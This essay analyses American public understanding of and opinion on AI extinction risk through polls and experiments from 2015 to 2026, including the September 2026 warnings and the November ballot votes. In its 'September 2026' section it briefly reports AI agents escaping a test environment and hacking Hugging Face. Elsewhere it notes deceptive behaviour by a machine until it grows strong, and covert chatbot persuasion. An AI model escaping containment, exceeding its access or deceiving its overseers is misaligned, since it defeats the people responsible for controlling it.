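Critch's conversations are weak evidence, since a driver has good reasons to agree politely with a passenger. But the commenter had no evidence that the driver would get stuck. They could both be right, because following an argument is easier than defending it against objections. If Critch is right, people who have heard the argument once should be able to repeat it to somebody else. If the commenter is right, many of them should drop it at the first objection, or believe an equally confident argument for the opposite conclusion. Researchers have mostly studied things that are easier to measure.

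### Spam filters and made-up answers

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, the Pew Research Center gave 11,004 American adults a six-question quiz about where AI is used in daily life. Only 30% answered all six correctly. About two-thirds knew that fitness trackers use AI to analyse exercise and sleep, but only about half knew that an email service uses it to spot spam. The quiz is now mainly of historical interest, and it tested whether people could recognise AI in products, not whether they had considered that a machine might design a better machine.

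Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) ran a more searching test, reported in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. In August 2025 they recruited 960 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to imagine using a chatbot called Waso. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 ways such a system can fail, many based on reported incidents. In one, the user asks Waso for African countries beginning with K, and it can't find any. In another, it suggests a recipe containing nuts for a guest with a nut allergy. Eight specialists checked whether each scenario illustrated the failure it was meant to.

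Each participant saw one scenario. Half saw only the first part, such as the request for a recipe, and had to describe something that could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong and judged how likely it was. In the first group, 28% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% described made-up answers. They rarely mentioned failures that begin before anyone types a question, such as a developer collecting data improperly or not being open about what a model can't do.

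The study covers chatbot mistakes, not extinction, but the blind spot it found also matters for Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard, which describes a machine that behaves well until it is strong. Until then, a user who looks only at the machine's answers would see nothing wrong, because the fault would lie in the goals its makers had given it. People who are good at catching a chatbot's mistakes may therefore be no better prepared for this argument than anyone else.

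Li and colleagues may have underestimated people's awareness, though. They asked for one thing that could go wrong, and someone who knew of five would probably have named the most obvious. With the nut recipe, the most obvious problem is also the most useful to think of. The answers show what came to mind first, and participants might have known about improper data collection if asked directly.

The sample was also unusual because 93% of participants used at least one generative AI tool and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey that the researchers cite. More than half of users called themselves proficient. Yet one participant described AI as "non biased and fact based", and most people who explained their view of its capabilities were entirely positive. The few non-users were more likely to bring up how companies get their data, and one called the technology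 theft. Using AI every day evidently teaches people to check its answers but doesn't seem to teach them much about how companies make it.

### Naming the ways the world could end

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, has instead measured salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind. Without first mentioning AI, it asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Otto explains in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that anyone whose list includes AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but "technology" isn't specific enough.

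On this measure, awareness among American participants rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in a fifth survey in the second half of 2026. With about 300 people in a survey, chance alone can move the result by about five points either way, but it is unlikely to explain the rise. Otto admits that some participants don't take the questions seriously and doesn't think 24% means much by itself.

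The word "aware" is also too strong. Someone who has read Bostrom but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are all more likely to kill everyone counts as unaware, just like someone who has never heard of the problem, while anyone who writes "robots" because they watched *The Terminator* last night counts as aware. The method does clearly show that AI is now among the dangers people think of when they think about extinction.

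The Observatory has also tried to raise awareness and measure the effect. *Paper summary* describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis in which 500 Americans and Dutch people listed three possible causes of human extinction and estimated the chance that AI would cause it within a century. Each then read or watched one of ten news items about the danger and answered the same questions again. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher, with the share ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

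The study had no control group, and its purpose wasn't hard to guess. If people are asked what could wipe out humanity, shown a video about AI doing so and then asked again, many will add AI to their lists just to be cooperative. More surprisingly, about 60% did not move AI up their lists. Some of them may have understood the video and still thought a pandemic more likely.

*AI x-risk in the news* reports that the Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven other items. An item from *The Economist* raised awareness in 52% of its readers, and one by Yudkowsky in *Time* did so in 48%. Two items from Fox News did so in only about 30%. More than 80% of participants trusted *The Economist* and *Time* at least somewhat, but fewer had any trust in Fox News, and the Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better. That is plausible, and it fits what Goldman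 and Lupia would predict about people who can't check a claim themselves. But only 50 people saw each item, so the gap between *The Economist* and *Time* amounts to two people. The gap of about 22 points between *The Economist* and Fox News is barely large enough to be unlikely by chance, and it is the widest of many possible comparisons. The items differed in length and argument as well as publisher.

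Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item. An article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, also in *Time*, raised it by about 4 points, so trust in the outlet can't explain the difference. Yudkowsky had written that everyone on Earth would die, and readers can absorb a frightening conclusion without absorbing the reasoning behind it.

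One reader of the first study objected that giving more people "a new nightmare" should not count as a success, and proposed asking whether society should fund research to make AI safe. The Observatory replied that people have a right to know and can handle their emotions. Neither measure would show whether people had understood what they read.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues. One was that language models might be easier to make safe than older kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may better interpret what people want. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

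Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the band around 50% to the band around 70%, but this overstates the change because the bands were up to 20 points wide. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same band both times.

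The evening had very different effects on people who had heard a lot about the subject before and people who hadn't.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

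The newcomers started with estimates similar to those of people who already knew the argument, so catching up doesn't explain why their estimates rose. By the end of the evening, they gave higher estimates than the people who knew the subject best. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most.

This seems to support the commenter who answered Critch. People who had already met the objections were harder to move, while newcomers, who first heard them in that same hour, mostly went along with the speaker. Critch could reply that newcomers should change their minds more because the argument was new to them. Both explanations fit the results, but the numbers are small, and only two "experts" lowered their estimates. They had also rated their own expertise only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed their idea of how much they had known.

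These percentages can't be generalised to the public, because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Before Soares began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have raised their estimates because they felt it was expected of them, though the survey was anonymous. Soares was also one of the two people who analysed the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, but they interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. Listeners can also feel clearer about a subject because a fluent speaker went through the difficult parts too quickly for them to notice.

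### Agreeing with both halves of a contradiction

Agreeing with a statement about AI can reveal little about whether a person understands it, as an October 2025 poll shows. YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo how likely they thought various futures were. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* reports that 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", while 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it.

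If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% of people called both futures likely, because 61% and 63% add up to 124%. The true share could be much larger.

Some of them may have been agreeing with whatever was put to them, a habit survey researchers have long known about. In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of another group agreed with the reverse. YouGov's first statement made agreement even easier because it began with the uncontroversial claim that AI will continue to improve. Someone thinking mainly about that half could say "likely" and hardly notice the rest.

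Others may have imagined a different scenario for each question. Someone might think there is a fair chance that AI stalls and a fair chance that it gets out of control. If those outcomes exclude each other, they can't both be more than 50% likely, but it can still be consistent to call both "somewhat likely", because the phrase doesn't have to mean more than 50%.

The two futures may be compatible. People lose control of forest fires and computer viruses, which aren't intelligent. An AI could be worse than people at many things and still copy itself across the internet faster than anyone could delete it. Someone with this in mind could give both answers without contradiction. Their view would be more careful than that of many people who gave only one, though it wouldn't rest on the argument from an intelligence explosion.

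These answers can mislead readers about what people fear. Jerry Hildenbrand, the columnist who reported the poll for Android Central, said he would have answered mostly as the majority did, and 53% had said AI was likely to destroy humanity. His reason was that scammers and propagandists would use AI to wreck society from within. That fear is reasonable, but a campaigner would be wrong to count him among the people worried about superintelligence, because he insisted that machinery is not intelligent and that programmers do all the thinking.

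A pollster could test some of this cheaply. They could ask half the sample whether they agree that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and the other half whether they agree that it will. If 60% of each half agreed, much of the agreement would come from habit. The pollster could also ask people to divide 100 points among several futures that can't all come true, which would force them to notice the conflict.

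### When the government renames the subject

A change in US government terminology creates a new problem for future polls. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies to letters, websites, reports and other documents, but not to laws or existing documents. The newspaper reported that the change was meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of the technology.

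The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Spam filters, which half of Americans failed to recognise as AI in 2022, therefore officially count as Super Intelligence, although they fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

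Suppose a pollster now asks whether the government should ban superintelligence. A man who has seen the new term on a federal website may think the question is about the chatbot his daughter uses for homework, and say no. Last year he might have imagined something out of science fiction and said yes. If support for a ban fell, campaigners might think they were losing the argument when people were only interpreting the question differently. The new term could also raise support for a ban, because someone who dislikes data centres might now back a ban on "SI" to stop them.

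The name people use may also come to signal which party they support. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using the old term. Something similar has happened with the climate. In an experiment published in 2011, 44% of Republicans accepted that "global warming" was happening, while 60% accepted that "climate change" was. The wording made almost no difference among Democrats. Answers to a poll on "Super Intelligence" could therefore reflect what people think of Trump.

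The effect may be small, because even the government doesn't use the new name consistently. Giella found a State Department page that described a project as an effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times. Representative Ted Lieu doubts that Congress will adopt the term except for systems that come close to its original meaning. Pollsters can guard against the effect by leaving out both names and describing what they mean, for example an AI that outperforms every human expert at nearly all mental work. They should also be careful when comparing answers from before and after the order.

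### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people. Two experiments took place in the United States, and the third was split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to limit the effect of differences in tone.

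The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. They didn't reliably lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines even rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair. Every group in the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, so people who read about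 extinction apparently still worry about present harms.

The experiments used an online survey to record people's reactions to a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. So they are evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to individuals, but much weaker evidence against it as it applies to governments.

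### How far one conversation can move people

Experiments with chatbots suggest that people can change their minds about something without understanding it, so a change of opinion is weak evidence of understanding. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, it quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

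Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues consider this mildly good news for democracy, because a chatbot can't make anyone sit through an open attempt at persuasion. The result is also somewhat reassuring about the covert persuasion that Hibbard feared, although eight weeks with one chatbot is a short trial.

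The 21 points are more troubling for anyone who wants to know whether the public understands AI risk. The quiet chatbot took whichever side its user didn't hold. The comparison makes sense only if the open one did the same. If it did, it moved supporters away from the policy and opponents towards it, and they can't all have been moving towards the truth. The commenter under Grace's essay feared this kind of persuasion, which works in either direction. The subject was economic policy, and people may hold firmer or weaker views about superintelligence, but a rise of 12 points among 15 newcomers at Harvard looks less impressive beside the 21 points.

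*Just the Facts* (2026) examined why talking to an AI makes people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. When the researchers told the AI to provide relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade, belief still fell by about 12 points. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did halving the length of its replies. The researchers concluded that evidence and argument accounted for most of the effect.

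If people respond to evidence even on conspiracy theories, where they are reputed to ignore it, they are probably responding to the reasoning when Critch explains AI risk to a driver. But people can respond to good reasons without being able to tell them from bad ones. For example, a juror who hears only the prosecution may weigh real evidence carefully and still convict an innocent person.

### Asking people to explain it back

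None of these studies scored people on whether they could explain why superintelligence might be dangerous. After describing an operation, doctors can check that a patient understands it by asking them to say in their own words what will happen and what could go wrong. Patients often nod throughout the description but then can't do this. Anyone who wants the public's informed consent to superintelligence ought to try the same check.

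A researcher could give people a two-page version of the argument and ask them a day later why a machine that designs machines differs from one that plays chess. The researcher could also ask whether the argument still works if the machine has no feelings (it does), and whether it would be weakened more by discovering that chatbots aren't conscious or that each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last. People who chose the second discovery would have noticed the problem of diminishing returns, though those who missed the argument and chose the first might be just as worried.

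The same researcher could show half the participants an equally polished case that AI will stay under human control, perhaps from Narayanan and Kapoor. If both halves moved towards the view they had read, the commenter would have been right to distrust easy agreement. If people who scored well on the questions moved less, or could say what was missing from the case they had read, Critch's confidence in Uber drivers would look much better founded. Testing participants again three months later would show how much of the change had lasted. Georgiadis did not measure how long the effect of her news items lasted, and the Harvard audience gave its last answers on the night of the event.

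Such a study wouldn't have to be expensive. Li and colleagues paid 960 people $1.82 each for about seven minutes, or roughly $1,750 in total. Marking the written answers would take longer than collecting them, and the markers would first have to agree on what a correct explanation is, which even experts on AI risk might find hard.

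## Public concern from 2015 to 2026, and what it changed

Finding out whether people understand superintelligence takes a careful study, but a pollster can ask in a single question whether they are worried. Pollsters have done so for more than ten years, and Americans have clearly become more worried. It is much less clear that their worry has changed any decision about superintelligence.

### The rise since 2015

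In spring 2015 the Monmouth University Poll telephoned 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". 44% were very or somewhat worried. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, the Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 805 adults the same question, and 55% were worried. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. Chance could produce a gap of six or seven points between samples of this size, so the overall rise was almost certainly real, though it may have been smaller than 11 points.

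The closest match since then is in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between 24 and 27 September, Quinnipiac asked 1,202 adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% in all. "Concerned" is a milder word than "worried", and "potentially" makes the statement easier to accept. The wording may therefore explain part of the rise since 2023, but it is less likely to explain why so many more people chose the strongest answer.

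Quinnipiac had also asked about the danger in May 2023. According to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023), 54% of 1,819 adults thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help. The 54% is not directly comparable with the 73%, even though the pollster is the same, because the earlier question made people choose between threat and help. Someone who expected AI to cure cancer but also feared it might kill everyone could report only one of those views.

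Worry about AI in general has risen too. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Among voters under 30, the increase was 13 points. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, young adults were the least worried about human extinction, at 46%, against 61% of people aged 55 and over. By autumn 2026, people under 30 were more likely than people over 60 to think AI was developing too fast. The polling questions differed, though, and young people may be thinking more about their careers than about extinction.

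In a 2015 Monmouth poll, 54% of people with no more than a high-school education were worried about human extinction from AI, compared with 28% of college graduates. Monmouth's announcement quoted a computer scientist who stressed how far machines were from human-level intelligence. But people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard nothing (44% and 47%), which suggests that worry wasn't simply due to a lack of knowledge. Monmouth again found similar levels of worry in 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, while the share who think AI does more harm than good also rose. People may overrate their own knowledge, but these polls give AI companies little reason to expect that familiarity will ease the public's fears.

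Most of this polling is American. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans and a median of 34% across the 25 countries. The question wasn't about extinction, so people who like AI in daily life might still fear superintelligence. But anyone who wants "strong public buy-in" before superintelligence goes ahead will probably get very different answers in different countries.

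### What people are afraid of

Politico's poll used a blunter question about the destruction of humanity. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity eventually, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

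Taken literally, the first figure means that more than 40 million American adults think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity. Most of them presumably still plan for the future. Some may believe their answer but carry on as before because they can't think what else to do, while others probably chose the top answer to show alarm. The word "eventually" also sets no deadline, so a person who expects the end in 500 years could give the same answer as one who expects it in five. The 63% therefore supports the claim that most Americans take the danger seriously, but not any particular estimate of its size.

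Some of the 73% who are concerned about human survival may fear people misusing AI more than a machine acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop a terrorist from using an AI that already exists, so people with this concern may want quite different policies from MIRI.

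### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Pollsters have also asked how fast AI should develop, and the answers depend heavily on the choices they offer. In August 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up.

Reuters and Ipsos finished an online poll of 1,277 adults on 20 September 2026 (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, The Straits Times). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran a poll from 24 to 28 September (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

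| Poll | Choices offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, August 2023 | Slow down or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether a slowdown would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
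| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Politico's question had no option to slow down. Respondents who wanted AI companies to take more care, but not to stop, had to choose between a pause and carrying on. They also had to accept the reason attached to their answer, even if they disagreed that AI was already good enough. Quinnipiac offered a slowdown as an option, and only 30% chose a temporary stop until someone could evaluate whether powerful systems were safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

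A politician can therefore fairly claim that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but not that most want a halt. These polls also don't show how large a slowdown people want. The AP-NORC answers are even less useful to her, because people can think something is going too fast without wanting the government to slow it down. Many people, for example, think rents are rising too fast but oppose rent control.

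Other poll questions are meant to present a trade-off. In The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% preferred companies to get AI right even if that took longer, while a surprisingly high 23% preferred fast progress with mistakes. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but people who already want a slowdown give up nothing by agreeing. It would be more revealing to ask whether people would accept a ten-year delay to a cancer treatment.

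Falling behind China is a more serious risk of slowing down, and President Trump gives it as his reason for not doing so. In a second YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, in September 2023, 67% of 1,118 people wanted to limit how powerful AI models could become even if American companies might fall behind, and 14% disagreed. Vox reports that most people rejected the China argument in all five versions the pollsters tried. Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to a race with countries like China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% put safe development ahead of keeping America's lead. People may change their minds if they learn that China has actually overtaken the United States, but their answers have been consistent so far.

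The poll results are also consistent across sponsors. Monmouth paid for its own polls, Quinnipiac worked with its university's schools of computing and business, and news organisations put their names to most of the rest. The AI Policy Institute had the clearest interest in the answer, but its 72% is close to the 77% who chose stopping or slowing in Quinnipiac's poll three years later. The institute's finding that 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence needs more caution, because Vox used that word for any system smarter than humans and equated it with artificial general intelligence. Bostrom's definition sets a much higher bar.

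### How much AI matters to voters

If Hibbard was right that lobbyists decide whatever the public doesn't care about, it isn't enough for people to tell pollsters they are concerned about AI. They also have to consider it important compared with other issues.

AI does badly by that test. Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. In July 2026, less than 0.5% of 1,200 adults named computers or technology, and the figure hadn't gone above 1% all year. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a similar Gallup question asked in many countries, where the economy came first, followed by work, politics and safety.

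Gallup's July poll came before the September warnings, but later polls found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked eleventh out of sixteen issues. A companion report, *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), found that half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, while 73% were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods.

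*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's October poll. AI and data centres came tenth of eleven, ahead of climate change, according to *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI. The institute also cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which less than 1% called AI and data centres their most important issue.

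But the Cato Institute also reports exit polls in which 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. These figures needn't conflict with the 1%. An Ohio voter asked to name only one issue may choose the price of petrol. If a pollster asks her about data centres, she may remember the one planned near her house and say truthfully that it mattered a lot. Such an issue can still decide her vote when she can't choose between the candidates on the economy.

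She may also be explaining a choice she made for other reasons. If she always votes for Democrats and her candidate spent the autumn attacking data centres, she may come to feel that the issue was a major factor in her vote. An exit poll can't distinguish between these two voters.

In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues. Lawmakers who hear that from their staff have little reason to act quickly on AI, even if three-quarters of their voters are concerned about human survival.

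### September 2026

Nearly all the autumn polls followed a run of alarming news. Pointer (2026) recalls in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that OpenAI acknowledged in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online community where developers share AI models. Early in September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned, fearing that AI could be on course to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who stayed at the company, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%.

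By the middle of the month Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown. OpenAI also cancelled a model release planned for October, citing safety, and put off selling shares to the public. Supporters of federal action included both Senator Bernie Sanders, a progressive independent, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump. Members of both parties proposed measures to regulate AI, but the House of Representatives was in recess until November, so no bill could get far.

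Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China. By early October the major AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that provides for internal and external reviews.

The voluntary accord is weaker than what people told Quinnipiac they wanted, which was for the government to require companies to meet independent standards. Companies can withdraw from it when a review becomes inconvenient. Public concern may be why Trump signed an accord at all, and at the end of September he also tried to improve AI's image by renaming it. But a voluntary accord suits the companies and the president better than it suits the 86%.

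### Whether the leaders moved the public

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so Amodei and Altman may have given people the idea. If so, the polls would be a poor argument for doing what the public wants, since the public would only be repeating what the companies had just said.

In 2023, 72% of Americans already wanted to slow AI development, while OpenAI's Sam Altman was saying that people in democracies should cheer on the company's success. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote at the time that ordinary people seemed much more cautious than the elite. Company leaders later came round to a view that most of the public had held for at least three years.

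Opinion also moved very little while the warnings were in the news. The share of Americans telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. But both questions were about AI's general effects, while the warnings were about extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory found that the proportion of Americans who list AI among the most likely causes of human extinction rose by ten points between December 2025 and the second half of 2026. The news may therefore have changed what people feared from AI more than their overall opinion of it.

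Company leaders are not obvious people to copy, either, since 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in them. As Lupia's model predicts, a warning can still be persuasive if the person giving it stands to lose money by it. About half of respondents in Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while another 26% thought it was marketing.

None of this rules out an earlier influence from experts and films. Scientists and executives had warned that AI could cause extinction in the spring of 2023, a few months before the AI Policy Institute's first poll, and films had done so for decades. A truck driver in Minnesota mentioned *The Terminator* when the Associated Press asked about AI. Nobody has measured what Americans would think about AI if they had never heard an expert or seen a film about it.

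Public opinion is an equally poor explanation for the leaders' change of mind. If most people wanted a slowdown in both 2023 and 2026, something else must explain why the companies first supported one in September 2026. The escaped agents and the resignation fit the timing better. Public concern may have made it easier for Altman and Amodei to speak, because they knew few voters would object, but this is a guess.

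### Whether AI has gone the way of climate change

Enough polls now report answers by party to check whether AI risk has become a partisan issue, as some feared. For comparison, the last row of the table covers climate, on which the parties have split.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour a federal agency for AI (Monmouth University Poll, January 2023) | 70% | 36% | 34 points |
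| See at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, September 2026) | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Want to pause development (Politico, September 2026) | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| Think AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Call AI very important to their vote (Pew Research Center, autumn 2026) | 54% | 34% | 20 points |
| Call environment and climate policy very important to their vote (Pew Research Center, autumn 2026) | 66% | 15% | 51 points |

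Politico's figures are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, and Pew's are for supporters of each party's candidates for Congress.

The parties are closest on whether AI is dangerous and furthest apart on whether a new federal agency should deal with it. The gap over the agency already existed in January 2023, before most politicians had said anything about extinction, and many Republicans would dislike a new federal agency for any purpose. So that gap is poor evidence that the debate about AI risk has divided people.

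Of these pollsters, only Fox News reports changes over time for the same question. Between late 2023 and late 2025, worry about AI rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents. The overall rise was 7 points, so worry among Republicans must have risen by less than that, if at all, which means the parties are slowly moving apart.

President Trump has played down the danger of AI, but 60% of the people who voted for him see at least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity. In a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a campaign group, only 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats trusted companies to put enough weight on safety. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that large majorities in both parties thought the big technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Pointer reports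 that 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

On this evidence, the feared politicisation has happened among politicians but not yet among voters, though it still could. Democrats will control Congress from January and Trump can veto what they pass, so Americans may soon see a series of votes on AI with nearly every Democrat on one side and the president on the other.

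### Worry without anything to do

The Minnesota truck driver, Ron Theusch, told the Associated Press that he could imagine driverless trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night, and that his biggest worry was losing his job. He said of where AI would end up, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He is right about his own influence, and the same is true of nearly everyone else, by the reasoning behind rational ignorance.

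It is hard to tell how many people feel as he does. Polls record how worried people say they are, which is a poor guide to whether they lie awake or have given up. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who were very stressed about what AI would do to their work. He thought other voters were angry less about any one thing AI was doing than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control.

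There is some evidence of anxiety about work and of helplessness, but hardly any about despair at the prospect of extinction. In November, many worried people found something they could do.

### What the November vote changed

Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, counts 41 local ballot contests on 3 November that affected data centres. Opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or objected to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. The wins were less of a national wave than they appear, because 21 of the approved restrictions were in Ohio, and some only required approval or dealt with zoning.

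Party made little difference to these results. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in a *Newsweek* webinar that Democratic and Republican areas had voted in much the same way. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, though they mostly still voted for Republican candidates.

The reporter Clara Ence Morse told PBS that politicians responded to voters' growing dislike of data centres by proposing new regulations and, in some cases, complete moratoriums. Mamo said that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. This is the clearest case of the public changing its leaders' positions. In Pew's autumn poll, 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres near them, while 8% liked such leaders.

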